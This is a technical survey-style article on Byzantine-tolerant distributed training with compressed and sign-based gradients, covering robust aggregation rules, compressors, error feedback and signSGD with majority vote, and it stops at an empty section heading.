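# Byzantine tolerance of sign-based and compressed gradient aggregation

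## Distributed training, Byzantine workers and compressed gradients

Byzantine-tolerant compressed training is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. The links between the computers are slow, so each computer sends a shortened version of its results. Some of the computers may also be broken or hostile, so the machine that combines the messages cannot trust any single one. Each problem has a large literature, but the literature on the combination is much smaller. It begins in 2018 with a method in which workers send only plus and minus signs and the server takes a majority vote. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) still describes the interplay as relatively underexplored.

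Both constraints are most severe outside the data centre. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, and in open collaborations, small companies and individuals lend computing power to a common project. Bandwidth is scarce in these settings, and nobody can vouch for every participant.

### The training loop

A model is a long list θ of d numbers, called its parameters. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on its data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one coordinate per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes little compute but makes the estimate noisy.

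In the distributed version a server holds the model and n workers hold the data. One round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters θ to every worker.
2. Each worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data and sends it back.
3. The server combines the n gradients into a single vector R.
4. The server replaces θ by θ − γR, where the learning rate γ sets the size of the step.

If every worker is honest, R is simply the average, which cancels much of the noise but offers no protection against an attacker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single worker with nonzero weight can make any fixed weighted sum of the messages equal any vector. For the plain average, it sends n times the desired result, minus the sum of the other workers' messages. If four honest workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for some coordinate,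 an attacker who controls a fifth worker can make the average −10 by sending −54. An attacker who doesn't know the other four messages can't hit −10 exactly, but can still ruin the step by sending any huge number.

### Byzantine workers and robust rules

A Byzantine worker is a participant that may send anything at all, whether because of a software bug, a failing memory chip, a poisoned dataset or an intruder. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on computers that must agree although some of them send false messages. Theorists usually assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers have access to the algorithm and every honest message, and coordinate what they send. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, a fraction φ = f/n, and their identities are hidden from the server. The server is trustworthy, and honest workers follow the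 protocol, though their gradients are noisy.

A Byzantine worker's data could be anything, so the server instead aims for parameters at which the average gradient of the honest workers is close to zero. This is impossible in general once f reaches n/2, because the server then cannot tell which half of the workers is honest.

The standard remedy is to replace the average in step 3 with a robust aggregation rule, whose output stays near the honest average whatever a minority of workers sends. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both rules for distributed gradient descent in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. Krum, which Blanchard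 and colleagues introduced, returns the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. A popular variant, MultiKrum, averages several of the vectors with the smallest sums.

These rules look quite different, but one inequality covers them all. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F robust with constant κ if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any n − f of them that might be the honest ones,

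‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average of the n − f honest vectors, and the sum runs over the same vectors. κ multiplies the honest spread, which is the average squared distance of the honest vectors from x̄. The squared error of a robust rule is therefore at most κ times this spread, so a smaller κ means a better rule.

Allouah and colleagues derived values of κ for the trimmed mean, both medians and Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) later lowered the bound for Krum slightly and gave the first bound for MultiKrum, which practitioners had preferred for years without proof that it was robust. The right-hand column gives the value of each formula for 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine.

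| Rule | Upper bound on κ | n = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.7 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − f vectors | (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))² | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.8 |
| Floor for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 |

The bound for the trimmed mean shrinks to zero as f does, but the bounds for the medians and Krum cannot. Suppose half of the honest workers send −1, the other half send +1, and one Byzantine worker also sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest spread is 1, but the median is +1, so its squared error equals the spread even with one attacker.

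Two kinds of preprocessing reduce this problem. Bucketing averages the messages in small random groups before the aggregation rule runs. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it (itself included). The resulting κ is at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1), which guarantees an improvement only when few workers are Byzantine. With 4 in 20, the factor 8f/(n − f) is 2, so the bound is larger than the original κ. Mixing seems to work much better in practice than the bound implies. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 17 workers with very uneven data, 4 of them Byzantine, and mixing raised Krum's lowest accuracy across five attacks from 10% to 70%.

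### Hiding inside honest disagreement

The floor in the last row of the table comes from a short argument, and much of the later work depends on it. Suppose there are 20 workers, at most 4 of them Byzantine, and for a single coordinate sixteen send 0 and four send 1. If the sixteen are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 0. But the four 1s could also come from honest workers with unusual data, and four of the 0s from attackers. The honest average is then 4/16 = 0.25 and the honest spread is 0.1875. The server can't distinguish the two cases from the messages, so it must return 0 in this case too, with a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the spread.

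An attacker can therefore do damage in proportion to how much the honest workers disagree, and no rule for combining a single round of messages prevents this. If the honest workers agreed perfectly, every robust rule would return their common value.

They disagree for several reasons. Random batches of examples give each gradient some noise. Workers with different data also have different exact gradients, and this data heterogeneity remains even if every worker uses its full dataset. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, bound it by

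(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ ζ² + B · ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²

where ℒᵢ is the loss on honest worker i's data and ℒ is the average of these losses. Many papers set B = 0. The term with B lets the workers differ more while the gradient is still large, early in training.

Heterogeneity limits how good the final model can get. For exact gradients, B = 0 and a suitable learning rate, Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds the algorithm finds parameters whose squared honest gradient is at most 4κζ² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. Longer training shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the residual error, 4κζ². Better algorithms can lower this error only so far, since earlier work had shown that no method can guarantee less than some constant times φζ².

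### Shortened gradients

A compressor is a function that encodes a gradient in fewer bits before the worker sends it. The crudest one keeps only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit instead of the usual 32. It discards magnitude, so 0.001 and 1,000 both become +1. Noise can also flip the sign, and the probability that a worker's sign is correct is the sign accuracy p. For example, if the true value of a coordinate is 0.1 and a worker's estimate has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, p is about 54%.

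Quantization rounds each value to one of a few levels. If the worker picks the level at random with the right probabilities, the rounded value is correct on average. For example, with levels 0 and 1, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

Sparsification sends K of the d coordinates and treats the others as zero. RandK picks the K coordinates at random and multiplies them by d/K to compensate for the missing ones. TopK picks the K coordinates with the largest absolute values. *Error Compensated Distributed SGD Can Be Accelerated* (2020) breaks ties in favour of the lower index, so the input fully determines the result.

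Theorists sort compressors by the kind of error they make. An unbiased compressor Q is random but right on average:

E[Q(x)] = x and E‖Q(x) − x‖² ≤ ω‖x‖²

For RandK, ω = d/K − 1. It keeps each coordinate with probability K/d and multiplies the kept ones by d/K, so the expected squared error in a coordinate is (d/K − 1) times that coordinate's square. If a worker sends 1% of its coordinates, ω = 99 and the expected squared error is 99 times the squared length of the gradient. The difference between a gradient and its compressed version is called compression noise. Averaging over many honest workers reduces this noise, but it also increases the spread among honest workers' messages, which is why Zhu and Ling (2021) argued in *BROADCAST* that compression noise does far more harm when Byzantine workers are present.

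A contractive compressor C may be wrong on average, but its squared error always stays a fixed fraction below the squared length of the input:

E‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − α)‖x‖², with 0 < α ≤ 1

TopK is contractive with α = K/d. Dividing the output of an unbiased compressor by ω + 1 makes the compressor contractive, so RandK without the rescaling also has α = K/d. Plain signs fit neither definition, because even a gradient close to zero becomes a vector of ±1s.

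For example, suppose the gradient is (4, 1, −2, 1), with squared length 22, and a worker sends one coordinate. TopK sends the 4 and has a squared error of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. RandK sends a random coordinate multiplied by 4, and its expected squared error is 3 × 22 = 66. In *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning*, Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues (2020) found that when a worker sent five coordinates of gradients from a quadratic problem and a logistic regression, TopK kept three to five times as much of the squared length as random selection.

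The price of TopK is its bias. A coordinate that is always small never gets through, however consistently it points one way. Error feedback corrects this by storing what compression dropped and adding it to the next message. Each worker i keeps a vector eᵢ, zero at the start, and in every round does the following:

1. Add the stored error to the new gradient: aᵢ = gᵢ + eᵢ.
2. Send the compressed sum C(aᵢ) to the server.
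3. Store the remainder: eᵢ = aᵢ − C(aᵢ).

Suppose the gradient is (2.5, 1) in every round and the worker uses TopK to send one coordinate. In rounds one and two it sends 2.5 for the first coordinate, and it stores the unsent second coordinate and adds it to the next gradient. In round three the sum is (2.5, 3), so the worker sends 3, the second coordinate's total over the three rounds. *Permutation Compressors for Provably Faster Distributed Nonconvex Optimization* (Szlendak, Tyurin and Richtárik, 2021) points out that training with a contractive compressor like TopK can diverge without some such correction.

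### The size of one message

ResNet-18, an image classifier that Gupta and colleagues use in their tests, has about 11 million parameters, so one gradient takes about 44 MB at 32 bits per coordinate. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate takes one bit instead of 32, which reduces the gradient to about 1.4 MB.

To send 1% of the coordinates, a worker transmits 110,000 values and the index of each. An index needs 24 bits, since 23 bits can count only to about 8.4 million. Each coordinate therefore takes 32 + 24 = 56 bits, or 7 bytes, and the message is about 0.77 MB, 57 times smaller than the uncompressed gradient. The indices take up 0.33 MB of that. If all workers use the same coordinates and know them in advance, they can omit the indices and send only 0.44 MB.

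These figures cover only traffic from a worker to the server. The server still sends the full 44 MB of parameters each round unless it compresses them too. Smaller messages also may not reduce total traffic, because training with noisier gradients may take more rounds.

### Attacks used in experiments

No experiment can try everything a Byzantine worker might send, so researchers test against a few standard attacks. In sign flipping, the worker computes its correct gradient and sends the negative. In a Gaussian-noise attack, it sends random numbers from a normal distribution instead of a gradient. In label flipping, it follows the protocol but computes its gradient on examples with wrong labels. *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022), for instance, exchanges the labels 0 and 1 in a two-class problem.

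Two other attacks directly exploit the variation among honest values. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate, and all send the mean shifted by z standard deviations. They choose z so that a few honest workers probably lie further out, which keeps the attackers from looking like outliers. With 24 attackers among 50 workers, two honest outliers are enough to give the attackers a majority on their side of the median, and the paper's formula gives z = 1.75. When all workers draw their data from the same source, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the gradients of the machines they control, without seeing the honest messages. In the paper's tests, corrupting 20% of the workers was enough to cut a classifier's accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small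 photographs in ten classes.

In inner-product manipulation, also known as "Fall of Empires" after the paper by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), every attacker sends −ε times the honest workers' average. The aim is to give the combined vector a negative inner product with the true gradient, so that the step raises the loss. Large values of ε work against the coordinate-wise median, while small values work against Krum, which gives the attackers' vectors excellent scores because they are identical and so at distance zero from one another.

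Xie and colleagues illustrate the danger with five numbers. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Yet this error is within the median's guarantee. The squared error is 0.04 and the honest spread is about 0.027, a ratio of 1.5, while no rule can guarantee a κ below 2 with two attackers among five workers. The robust-rule inequality limits the distance from the honest average, but when that average is small compared with the spread, a nearby vector can still point the wrong way. This eventually happens in most training runs, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a solution and the noise does not.

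Compression also restricts attackers slightly. Gorbunov and colleagues note that when workers are supposed to send K coordinates, the server can recognise and ban one that sends more. An attacker therefore has to keep to the format, and under a sign compressor the worst message it can send is a vector of wrong signs.

### Notation

Papers in this field reuse letters for different things. The number of workers is n for Blanchard and colleagues and m for Yin and colleagues, while for Baruch and colleagues m counts the corrupted ones. Rammal and colleagues write δ for the Byzantine fraction. A single set of symbols avoids the confusion:

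| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, f, φ | number of workers, number of Byzantine workers, and the fraction f/n |
| d, K | number of coordinates in a gradient, and number that a sparsifying worker sends |
| κ | constant of a robust rule: squared error at most κ times the honest spread |
| ω | compression variance of an unbiased compressor |
| α | contraction constant of a contractive compressor |
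| p | sign accuracy: probability that an honest worker's sign for a coordinate matches that of the true gradient |
| ζ², B | bounds on data heterogeneity: a fixed part, and a part proportional to the squared gradient |

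## 2018 and 2019: sign gradients with a majority vote

The first method to combine one-bit messages with some tolerance of hostile workers began as a way to save bandwidth. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) sent only the sign of each gradient coordinate to speed up training on many machines. Sign-based optimizers go back at least to RPROP in 1993, but researchers had valued RPROP for its fast and robust convergence, not for short messages. Later that year, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) proved in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Byzantine Fault Tolerant* that the same algorithm withstands a certain kind of attacker as long as the attackers are a minority.

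### One round of voting

Sending signs instead of full gradients shortens only the messages to the server. If 15 workers each send a sign and the server returns the sum, that sum can take 16 values, so the reply needs four bits per coordinate. Adding workers increases the number of bits. In signSGD with majority vote, the server returns only the sign of the sum. The workshop abstract *Compression by the signs* describes this as the first scheme with one-bit messages in both directions and a meaningful convergence guarantee.

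Each worker keeps its own copy of the parameters θ and a running average mᵢ of its gradients, which starts at zero. One round has five steps:

1. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ, averaged over a batch of b examples.
2. It updates its running average: mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ.
3. It sends the sign of every coordinate of mᵢ to the server.
4. The server adds up the n sign vectors and sends the sign of each total, V, back to all workers.
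5. Every worker updates its parameters: θ ← θ − γ(V + λθ).

The momentum constant β sets how much weight the old gradients keep. With β = 0, the worker sends the sign of its latest gradient, and the algorithm is signSGD. With β above zero, it is called Signum, short for the sign of the momentum. Bernstein and colleagues suggest starting with β = 0.9 and a learning rate γ of 0.0001. The weight decay term λθ pulls the parameters slightly towards zero to counter overfitting. Because all workers apply the same update, their copies of the model stay identical and the server never has to send the parameters. For ResNet-18, the server's reply therefore shrinks to 1.4 MB, the same size as a worker's message.

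The vote also limits each worker to one unit of influence per coordinate. The attacker that could drag the average of four honest workers to −10 can now only add −1 to the total, and it loses four to one. With f attackers, the result can be reversed only where the correct side leads by fewer than f votes among the honest workers.

With an odd number of workers, the majority sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median, so the vote shares the median's weakness. In the five-number example of Xie and colleagues, the average of the honest values is positive, but the majority vote is negative, three to two. The two attackers won only because one honest worker's noisy gradient also had the wrong sign. The number of attackers the vote can tolerate therefore depends on how often honest signs are correct.

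### How often an honest sign is correct

For a single coordinate, let g be the true gradient and σ the standard deviation of a worker's noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is S = |g|/σ. Bernstein and colleagues assume that the noise is unimodal and symmetric, which means that its distribution has a single peak and the same shape on both sides of the mean. Normally distributed noise is one example. They then show that

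P(wrong sign) ≤ ½ − S/(2√3) if S ≤ 2/√3 ≈ 1.15

P(wrong sign) ≤ 2/(9S²) if S > 2/√3

If the true gradient g is positive, the sign is wrong only when the noise is below −g. The proof bounds the probability of this with an inequality that Gauss published in 1823, which limits how often a variable with a single peak falls far from that peak. Because the noise is symmetric, the peak is at the true gradient and only half of the large deviations point the wrong way, which halves Gauss's bound.

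If the noise is ten times as large as the gradient, then S = 0.1 and the probability of a wrong sign is at most 0.5 − 0.1/3.46 = 0.471. A worker's sign is then only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but under this assumption it is never less reliable. The table compares the bound with the exact error for normal noise.

| S | Upper bound on the error | Exact error for normal noise |
|---|---|---|
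| 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.460 |
| 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.023 |

A majority vote is more reliable than a single worker's sign. With normal noise and S = 0.1, the sign accuracy p is 54%. If honest workers vote independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time with 101 workers and more than 99% of the time with 1,001.

To check the assumption, Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and plotted the gradients of three randomly chosen weights at the start of epochs 0, 1 and 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The distributions were all close to unimodal and symmetric. Three weights out of 11 million are a small sample, but the central limit theorem also supports the assumption, because each gradient is an average over a batch of 128 examples and such averages are roughly normal. The assumption matters because skewed noise, or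 differences between workers' data, can make most honest workers send the wrong sign.

The same group also measured S during training. It had fallen below 1.15 in every coordinate by about epoch 40, and it stayed there. Individual signs therefore carry little information late in training, and the result depends on the vote.

### Blind attackers and the 50% theorem

An attacker that knew the true gradient could vote against it every time. Bernstein and colleagues exclude such attackers by considering only "blind multiplicative adversaries". A blind attacker computes a gradient estimate as an honest worker would, then multiplies each coordinate by the matching coordinate of a vector v. It may choose any v, but must do so before seeing its estimate, and it cannot coordinate with other attackers. It can, for example, rescale its gradient, invert it or randomise its signs.

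The definition excludes some simple faults as well as clever attacks. A broken worker that sends +1 for every coordinate is not blind in this sense, because it would have to choose a v that matches the signs of an estimate it has not yet seen.

For blind attackers, the proof that the vote tolerates any minority has four steps.

The size of v is irrelevant because the worker sends only signs. For each coordinate, the attacker can only choose whether to invert the sign of its estimate.

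Second, inverting the sign is the attacker's most harmful choice. The attacker's estimate has the correct sign with probability p, which is at least ½, so the inverted sign is correct with probability 1 − p, which is at most ½.

Third, suppose that all f attackers invert everything. The expected number of correct votes is

(n − f)p + f(1 − p) = n/2 + (1 − 2φ) · n · (p − ½)

Without attackers, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half of n by n(p − ½). The attackers multiply this margin by 1 − 2φ, which stays positive as long as φ is below one half. The variance of the count is np(1 − p) with or without attackers, because an inverted sign has the same variance as an honest one.

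Fourth, Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a variable falls far below its mean, turns the margin and the variance into a bound on the chance that the vote fails. Together with the bound on wrong signs, it gives

P(wrong vote) ≤ 1 / ((1 − 2φ) · √n · S)

According to this bound, 100 workers including 20 inverting attackers do as well as 36 honest workers, since (1 − 0.4)² × 100 = 36. The bound is loose for small groups. With seven workers and S = 0.1, it is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The exact probabilities are easy to calculate, and the table gives them for seven workers whose own estimates are right 54% of the time.

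| Inverting attackers among 7 workers | Expected correct votes | Probability that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.78 | 58.7% |
| 1 | 3.70 | 56.2% |
| 2 | 3.62 | 53.8% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 51.3% |

With two attackers, the seven workers' vote is about as accurate as one honest worker alone. With three, it is still right slightly more than half the time. "Robust up to 50%" therefore means that training still makes progress on average, though possibly very slowly.

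The 50% figure also depends heavily on the attackers being blind to the true gradient. The variance calculation works because a blind attacker often votes correctly by accident. At p = 54%, an inverter casts a correct vote 46% of the time. Colluding attackers that know the true gradient can vote incorrectly every time, so far fewer of them can control the vote.

### The convergence rate and its batch size

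To get from a single vote to a whole training run, Bernstein and colleagues add up the expected progress over T rounds of signSGD, without momentum or weight decay. They assume that each worker's batch contains b = T examples, so each worker processes N = T² examples in total. For a suitable learning rate, they prove that

[(1/T) · Σ E‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖₁]² ≤ (4/√N) · [‖σ‖₁/((1 − 2φ)√n) + √(‖L‖₁ · (ℒ₀ − ℒ\*))]²

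The left-hand side is the square of the average gradient size over the run, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. On the right, ‖σ‖₁ is the noise of a single example's gradient summed over all coordinates, ‖L‖₁ is the curvature of the loss summed the same way, and ℒ₀ − ℒ\* is the gap between the initial loss and a lower bound on the loss. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as N grows, so in this setting the attackers leave no residual error and only multiply the noise term by 1/(1 − 2φ). This factor is 1.67 when a fifth of the workers are attackers and 7 when three of seven are.

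The theorem's weak point is that it requires far larger batches than are normal in practice. A wrong vote in a coordinate reduces progress in proportion to |g|, while the bound on its probability is proportional to σ/|g|. The product doesn't depend on |g|, so the bound on the damage doesn't shrink as training approaches a solution. The proof reduces this bound by averaging over ever larger batches, since a batch of size b cuts the noise by a factor of √b. Eighty epochs on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, take about 114,000 rounds with seven workers and 128 photographs per worker. For a run of that length, the theorem would require each worker to process 114,000 photographs in every round instead of 128.

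Bernstein and colleagues point out that, in theory, large batches let a worker process N examples in only √N rounds of communication, but they concede that workers may be unable to handle such batches in reasonable time. They expected that the result could be extended to small batches, since they had proved in the same paper that a single honest worker converges with a batch of one example. That proof gives less weight to coordinates with a low signal-to-noise ratio, counting each as g²/σ instead of |g|.

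In *Enhancing SignSGD*, Chen and Wang (2026) derived a similar small-batch result and restated it in terms of the ordinary gradient size. This second bound never falls below ‖σ‖₁/√b, however long training runs. Momentum can remove this floor. In *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proved that Signum on a single machine converges with constant batches and without any assumption about the shape of the noise. They give the newest gradient a weight of order 1/√T, so the running average covers roughly the last √T gradients and reduces noise much as a large batch would. Neither analysis includes attackers.

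Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They call their attacker model "not the most general one", since it excludes attackers who cooperate. They also aim to prove only that training reaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and do not address how good that point is. The theorem therefore does not rule out attackers steering the model towards a worse solution than honest workers would have found. The title in the conference record, *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, omits the word "Byzantine". This is more accurate, because a Byzantine worker may send anything, while a blind attacker is restricted in what it can send.

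### Tests with inverted signs

For their main robustness test, Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet using seven rented cloud machines with one graphics processor each. Between zero and three machines computed their signs correctly and then sent the opposite. The group tuned the learning rate and other settings without attackers, kept them the same throughout, and switched off weight decay for simplicity.

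The network still learned when three of the seven workers, or 43%, inverted their signs, which is the largest possible minority. Training became slightly unstable at that level, and a lower learning rate stabilised it. This fits the calculation for seven workers, in which three inverting workers leave the vote barely better than chance. A smaller step limits the damage from each wrong vote and gives the errors more rounds to cancel out.

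The test went beyond the theorem by using Signum with ordinary batches. But its attack was the worst that blind attackers can mount, according to the theorem, and the test did not include attackers that coordinate.

A second test compared the vote with MultiKrum, a robust rule that averages the vectors closest to their neighbours. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven workers, using a batch size of 64 per worker and no momentum or weight decay. One type of attacker multiplied its gradient by −10. The other multiplied it by 10 and then randomised the sign of each coordinate. MultiKrum takes the expected number of attackers, f, as an input and requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of workers. They set f to two, the maximum for seven workers.

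With more than two attackers, MultiKrum failed catastrophically, while the majority vote lost accuracy more gradually. This is an advantage of the vote, which needs no estimate of f. It is weaker evidence that voting is better overall, because MultiKrum failed only outside the range it was designed for. The attacks also suited the vote, because taking signs removes the factor of 10 before it reaches the server.

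### Fewer bits, less time and lower accuracy

Each message is 32 times smaller than a full-precision gradient, but the gain in speed was smaller. Bernstein and colleagues found that communication, including the time for compression, was often four times faster than with NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between graphics processors. They trained with PyTorch, which could not handle one-bit values, so they wrote their own code to pack the signs together. All traffic also passed through a single server, which became a bottleneck. They expected further work on the code to bring the speedup closer to 32 times.

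Total training time fell by about 25% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 7 to 15 machines and connections of up to 10 gigabits per second. Shorter messages don't reduce the time workers spend computing gradients, which limits the saving. If communication takes a third of the total time, for example, making it four times faster saves 25%, and making it 32 times faster saves only 32%. In a test on three machines, a version of QSGD that randomly rounds each coordinate to −1, 0 or +1 compressed gradients about five times further than signs did. It converged about as well, but the extra time saved was small compared with the time spent computing gradients.

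Bernstein and colleagues also trained a language model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared Signum with Adam, a widely used optimizer. Signum completed each epoch about three times faster but made less progress per epoch. After two hours, the two models predicted text about equally well.

On ImageNet, the models trained by majority vote had slightly lower test accuracy than those trained with SGD. The vote is probably not the main cause, because a similar gap appears when a single worker uses signs. In the first signSGD paper, Bernstein and colleagues found that Signum matched Adam on ImageNet but was about 2% less accurate than SGD with well-tuned weight decay. Chen and Wang later trained ResNet-18 on one worker and measured 90.82% accuracy for Signum against 91.38% for SGD on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the gap was much wider, at about 65% against 77%.

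Chen and Wang attribute part of this gap to the loss of magnitudes, and closed most of the gap by adding random noise before taking the sign. With the noise, a large coordinate almost always keeps its sign but a small one often flips, so the average step over many rounds reflects the size of small coordinates as well as their direction. Signum reached about 76% on CIFAR-100 with noise that faded during training. They did not test the method with several workers or a majority vote.

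## 2019 to 2021: when honest workers' signs mislead the vote

A majority vote only works if honest workers' signs are right more often than wrong. The 50% theorem ensures this by assuming symmetric noise with a single peak and the same data for every worker. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups showed that without these conditions the vote can fail even when there are no attackers. Their fixes let the size of a gradient influence the result again, which usually weakens the protection against attackers.

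### Skewed noise and unequal data

In an example of skewed noise from *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, a worker's gradient for some coordinate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The true gradient is the average, 5 − 0.9 = 4.1, which is positive, but the worker sends a minus sign nine times out of ten. Voting makes this worse, since with seven such workers the majority is wrong 99.7% of the time.

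Larger batches solve this problem. If each worker averages ten draws before taking the sign, a single 50 outweighs nine −1s, and the sign accuracy p rises from 10% to 65%. With 50 draws it is above 99%.

Larger batches don't help when the workers have different data. Suppose three honest workers compute exact gradients of +1, +1 and −10. The average is −2.67, so the parameter should increase, but the majority vote is positive, so it decreases. The gradients have no sampling noise, so larger batches would not change the votes.

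In 2020, Chen, Chen and colleagues followed a similar case through a whole run in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*. Their three workers have the losses (θ − 1)²/2, (θ − 2)²/2 and (θ − 10)²/2. The average loss is lowest at 4.33, the mean of 1, 2 and 10. SignSGD starts near zero, climbs to the median, 2, and stays there, although the average loss still has a gradient of −2.33 there. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would not change the result, and this insensitivity to extreme values is also why the vote resists attackers.

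### Error feedback and the return of magnitudes

*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives simple problems that signSGD can't solve even on one machine. In the first, the loss is θ/4 on the interval from −1 to 1, and the noise is again skewed: the gradient estimate is 4 with probability ¼ and −1 otherwise. With step size γ, one step of SGD lowers the expected loss by γ/16, while one step of signSGD raises it by γ/8.

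Their second example has no noise. The loss is ε|θ₁ + θ₂| + |θ₁ − θ₂|, which is minimized at (0, 0). If ε = 0.3 and training starts at (1, 1), the gradient alternates between (1.3, −0.7) and (−0.7, 1.3). Its average is (0.3, 0.3), so both parameters should fall. But the signs alternate between (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so each step lowers one parameter by as much as it raises the other, and θ₁ + θ₂ stays at 2 whatever the step sizes.

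This loss has kinks, but Karimireddy and colleagues found the same behaviour in a smooth least-squares problem with batches of one example. They proved that it occurs whenever every data point has either the same pattern of signs or its exact opposite. Real data with thousands of features will rarely meet that condition, so the theorem is stronger evidence that signSGD can fail than that it often fails.

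Error feedback fixes all of these cases. EF-signSGD adds the stored error to γg, takes the sign of each entry of the sum, and multiplies the signs by the average absolute value of the entries. This scaling makes the sign a contractive compressor, with α = ‖v‖₁²/(d‖v‖₂²) for an input v. This α is 1 if all entries are equally large and 1/d if only one is nonzero. It stayed above 0.13 when Karimireddy and colleagues trained VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

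The table applies EF-signSGD to the second example, with all values in units of γ.

| Round | Gradient | Gradient plus stored error | Step to subtract | New stored error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.3, −0.7) | (1.3, −0.7) | (1, −1) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| 2 | (−0.7, 1.3) | (−0.4, 1.6) | (−1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1.3, −0.7) | (1.9, −0.1) | (1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| 4 | (−0.7, 1.3) | (0.2, 2.2) | (1.2, 1.2) | (−1, 1) |

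For three rounds the signs cancel as before, while the stored error grows in the neglected direction. In round four the error is large enough to make both signs positive, so both parameters fall.

The convergence proof follows the point θ − e, where training would be if it had already applied the stored error e. This point moves by exactly −γg in every round, like ordinary SGD. The stored error stays bounded, so θ is never far away, and on a smooth loss the gradients at the two points are nearly equal. With γ = 1/√(T + 1), the result after T rounds is

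min E‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ (4(ℒ₀ − ℒ\*) + LG²) / (2√(T + 1)) + 4L²G²(1 − α) / (α²(T + 1))

where L measures the curvature of the loss and G² bounds the expected squared length of a gradient estimate. Compression affects only the second term, which shrinks faster than the first. After a number of rounds of order 1/α², training is about as fast as with uncompressed gradients.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the test accuracy in percent.

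| Batch size | SGD with momentum | signSGD, scaled | Signum | EF-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.4 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| 32 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 38.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |

The signSGD in this test also multiplied its signs by the average absolute value, so its collapse at batch size 8 shows that restoring the magnitude isn't enough without the stored error.

All of these results are for a single worker. With several workers, the scale factor uses almost no bandwidth (32 bits per layer of the network), but it removes the limit of one vote per worker. If the server averages the scaled signs, a single attacker can control the step by sending a huge scale factor, as with uncompressed gradients. The server then needs a robust aggregation rule again, and later methods combined error feedback with such rules.

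### Noise that moves the median towards the mean

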